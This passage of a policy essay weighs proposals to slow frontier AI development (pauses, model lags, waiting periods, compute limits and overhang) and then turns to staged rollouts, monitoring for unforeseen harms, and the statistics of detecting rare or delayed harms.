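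Lifland believes that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an early pause in AI research, then an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland writes for, suggests a stronger form of delay in which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Representative Greg Casar wants to go further and ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

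In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supports mandatory risk assessments and testing but worries that companies could satisfy them only on paper. He also thinks Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI can be made safe.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford the fixed costs of complying and small ones can't (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026, a reposted Axios article). He would instead let product liability discipline the companies, which he says can slow down without the government's help (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). The cost argument is stronger against compulsory audits than against the wait itself, which would cover only significantly more capable frontier models. Liability also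 works less well for a harm so large that no company could pay for it.

### What a delay does

Delaying an intervention also has side effects, and they may be as hard to forecast as those of the intervention itself. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The same concern applies on a smaller scale if one company waits 90 days and its rivals don't, which is why he wants a law that binds them all.

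A delay can also end badly. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on the computing power that companies may use to train models leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or companies evade it, and if they can then catch up with where they would have been. Suppose companies' computing power doubles every year and a limit holds training at today's level for two years. If the limit then disappears overnight, companies can immediately train with four times as much computing power, and nobody has experience with the levels in between. Raising the limit gradually would avoid the jump.

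The blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can predict exactly when extra time will be most valuable. A pause that comes too early stops progress when safety work can achieve relatively little, and it prevents people from learning when the critical period will come. The post therefore recommends controls that regulators can tighten or loosen, such as a limit that rises at an adjustable rate. This is a good argument against a single pause of fixed length, but the proposal assumes that regulators will notice the critical period in time to tighten the controls.

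A waiting period can be adjusted in this way, and little is lost by trying one. Its main weakness is that 60 to 90 days may be too short for anyone to learn enough to justify stopping. Regulators could address this by deciding in advance which findings would extend the wait. Without such a rule, the period is likely to end on schedule whatever the testers have found, because the company will be ready to proceed and its critics will have no agreed grounds for an extension.

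### Outcomes that nobody listed

Robust methods and regret tables cover only the futures that somebody has written down. Staging gives some protection against the others because fewer people are exposed at first. Suppose the chance that the ministry's measure works is 0.9, so that a full rollout is worth 10 more than staging. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of an unknown harm that would reduce the value by 2,000 after a full rollout, or by 200 if the ministry catches it during the first stage. This subtracts 20 from the expected value of a full rollout and 2 from that of staging, so staging is now better. The 1% and the 2,000 are guesses, but allowing for an unknown harm shifts the comparison toward staging whatever the exact figures, as long as the harm grows with the number of people affected and shows up early.

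Triggers help less with unexpected problems, because planners choose them to catch the problems they expect. Monitoring emissions under the Schiphol plan, for example, would not reveal a new illness among baggage handlers. Ministries can partly fix this by monitoring broad outcomes, such as all hospital admissions or all complaints, and comparing them with those of a similar group that hasn't yet received the measure. If each group has 10,000 people and 10% of them normally go to hospital in a year, a rise to 11.2% in the group that received the measure would have about an 80% chance of being distinguishable from random variation. This comparison can reveal harm whose cause nobody foresaw, so officials should be allowed to stop a rollout before they can explain what is going wrong.

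A small first stage will usually miss rare harms. If a measure seriously injures one person in 10,000, a first stage with 1,000 people has less than a 10% chance of including one case.

Some harms appear only at scale, like the traffic swings a navigation app can cause once enough drivers use it. Adding users in steps helps, because the first signs of instability may appear well before everyone has the app. Each step should be small enough that the ministry could cope if the trouble started there.

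Trials can miss harms that take a long time to appear. The cancers that asbestos causes usually take decades to develop, so even a careful five-year trial of asbestos insulation would have found few or none of them. Since a government can't wait 40 years before every decision, it can keep records of who received a measure and when. If a harm appears later, doctors can use the records to trace its cause and find the other people at risk.
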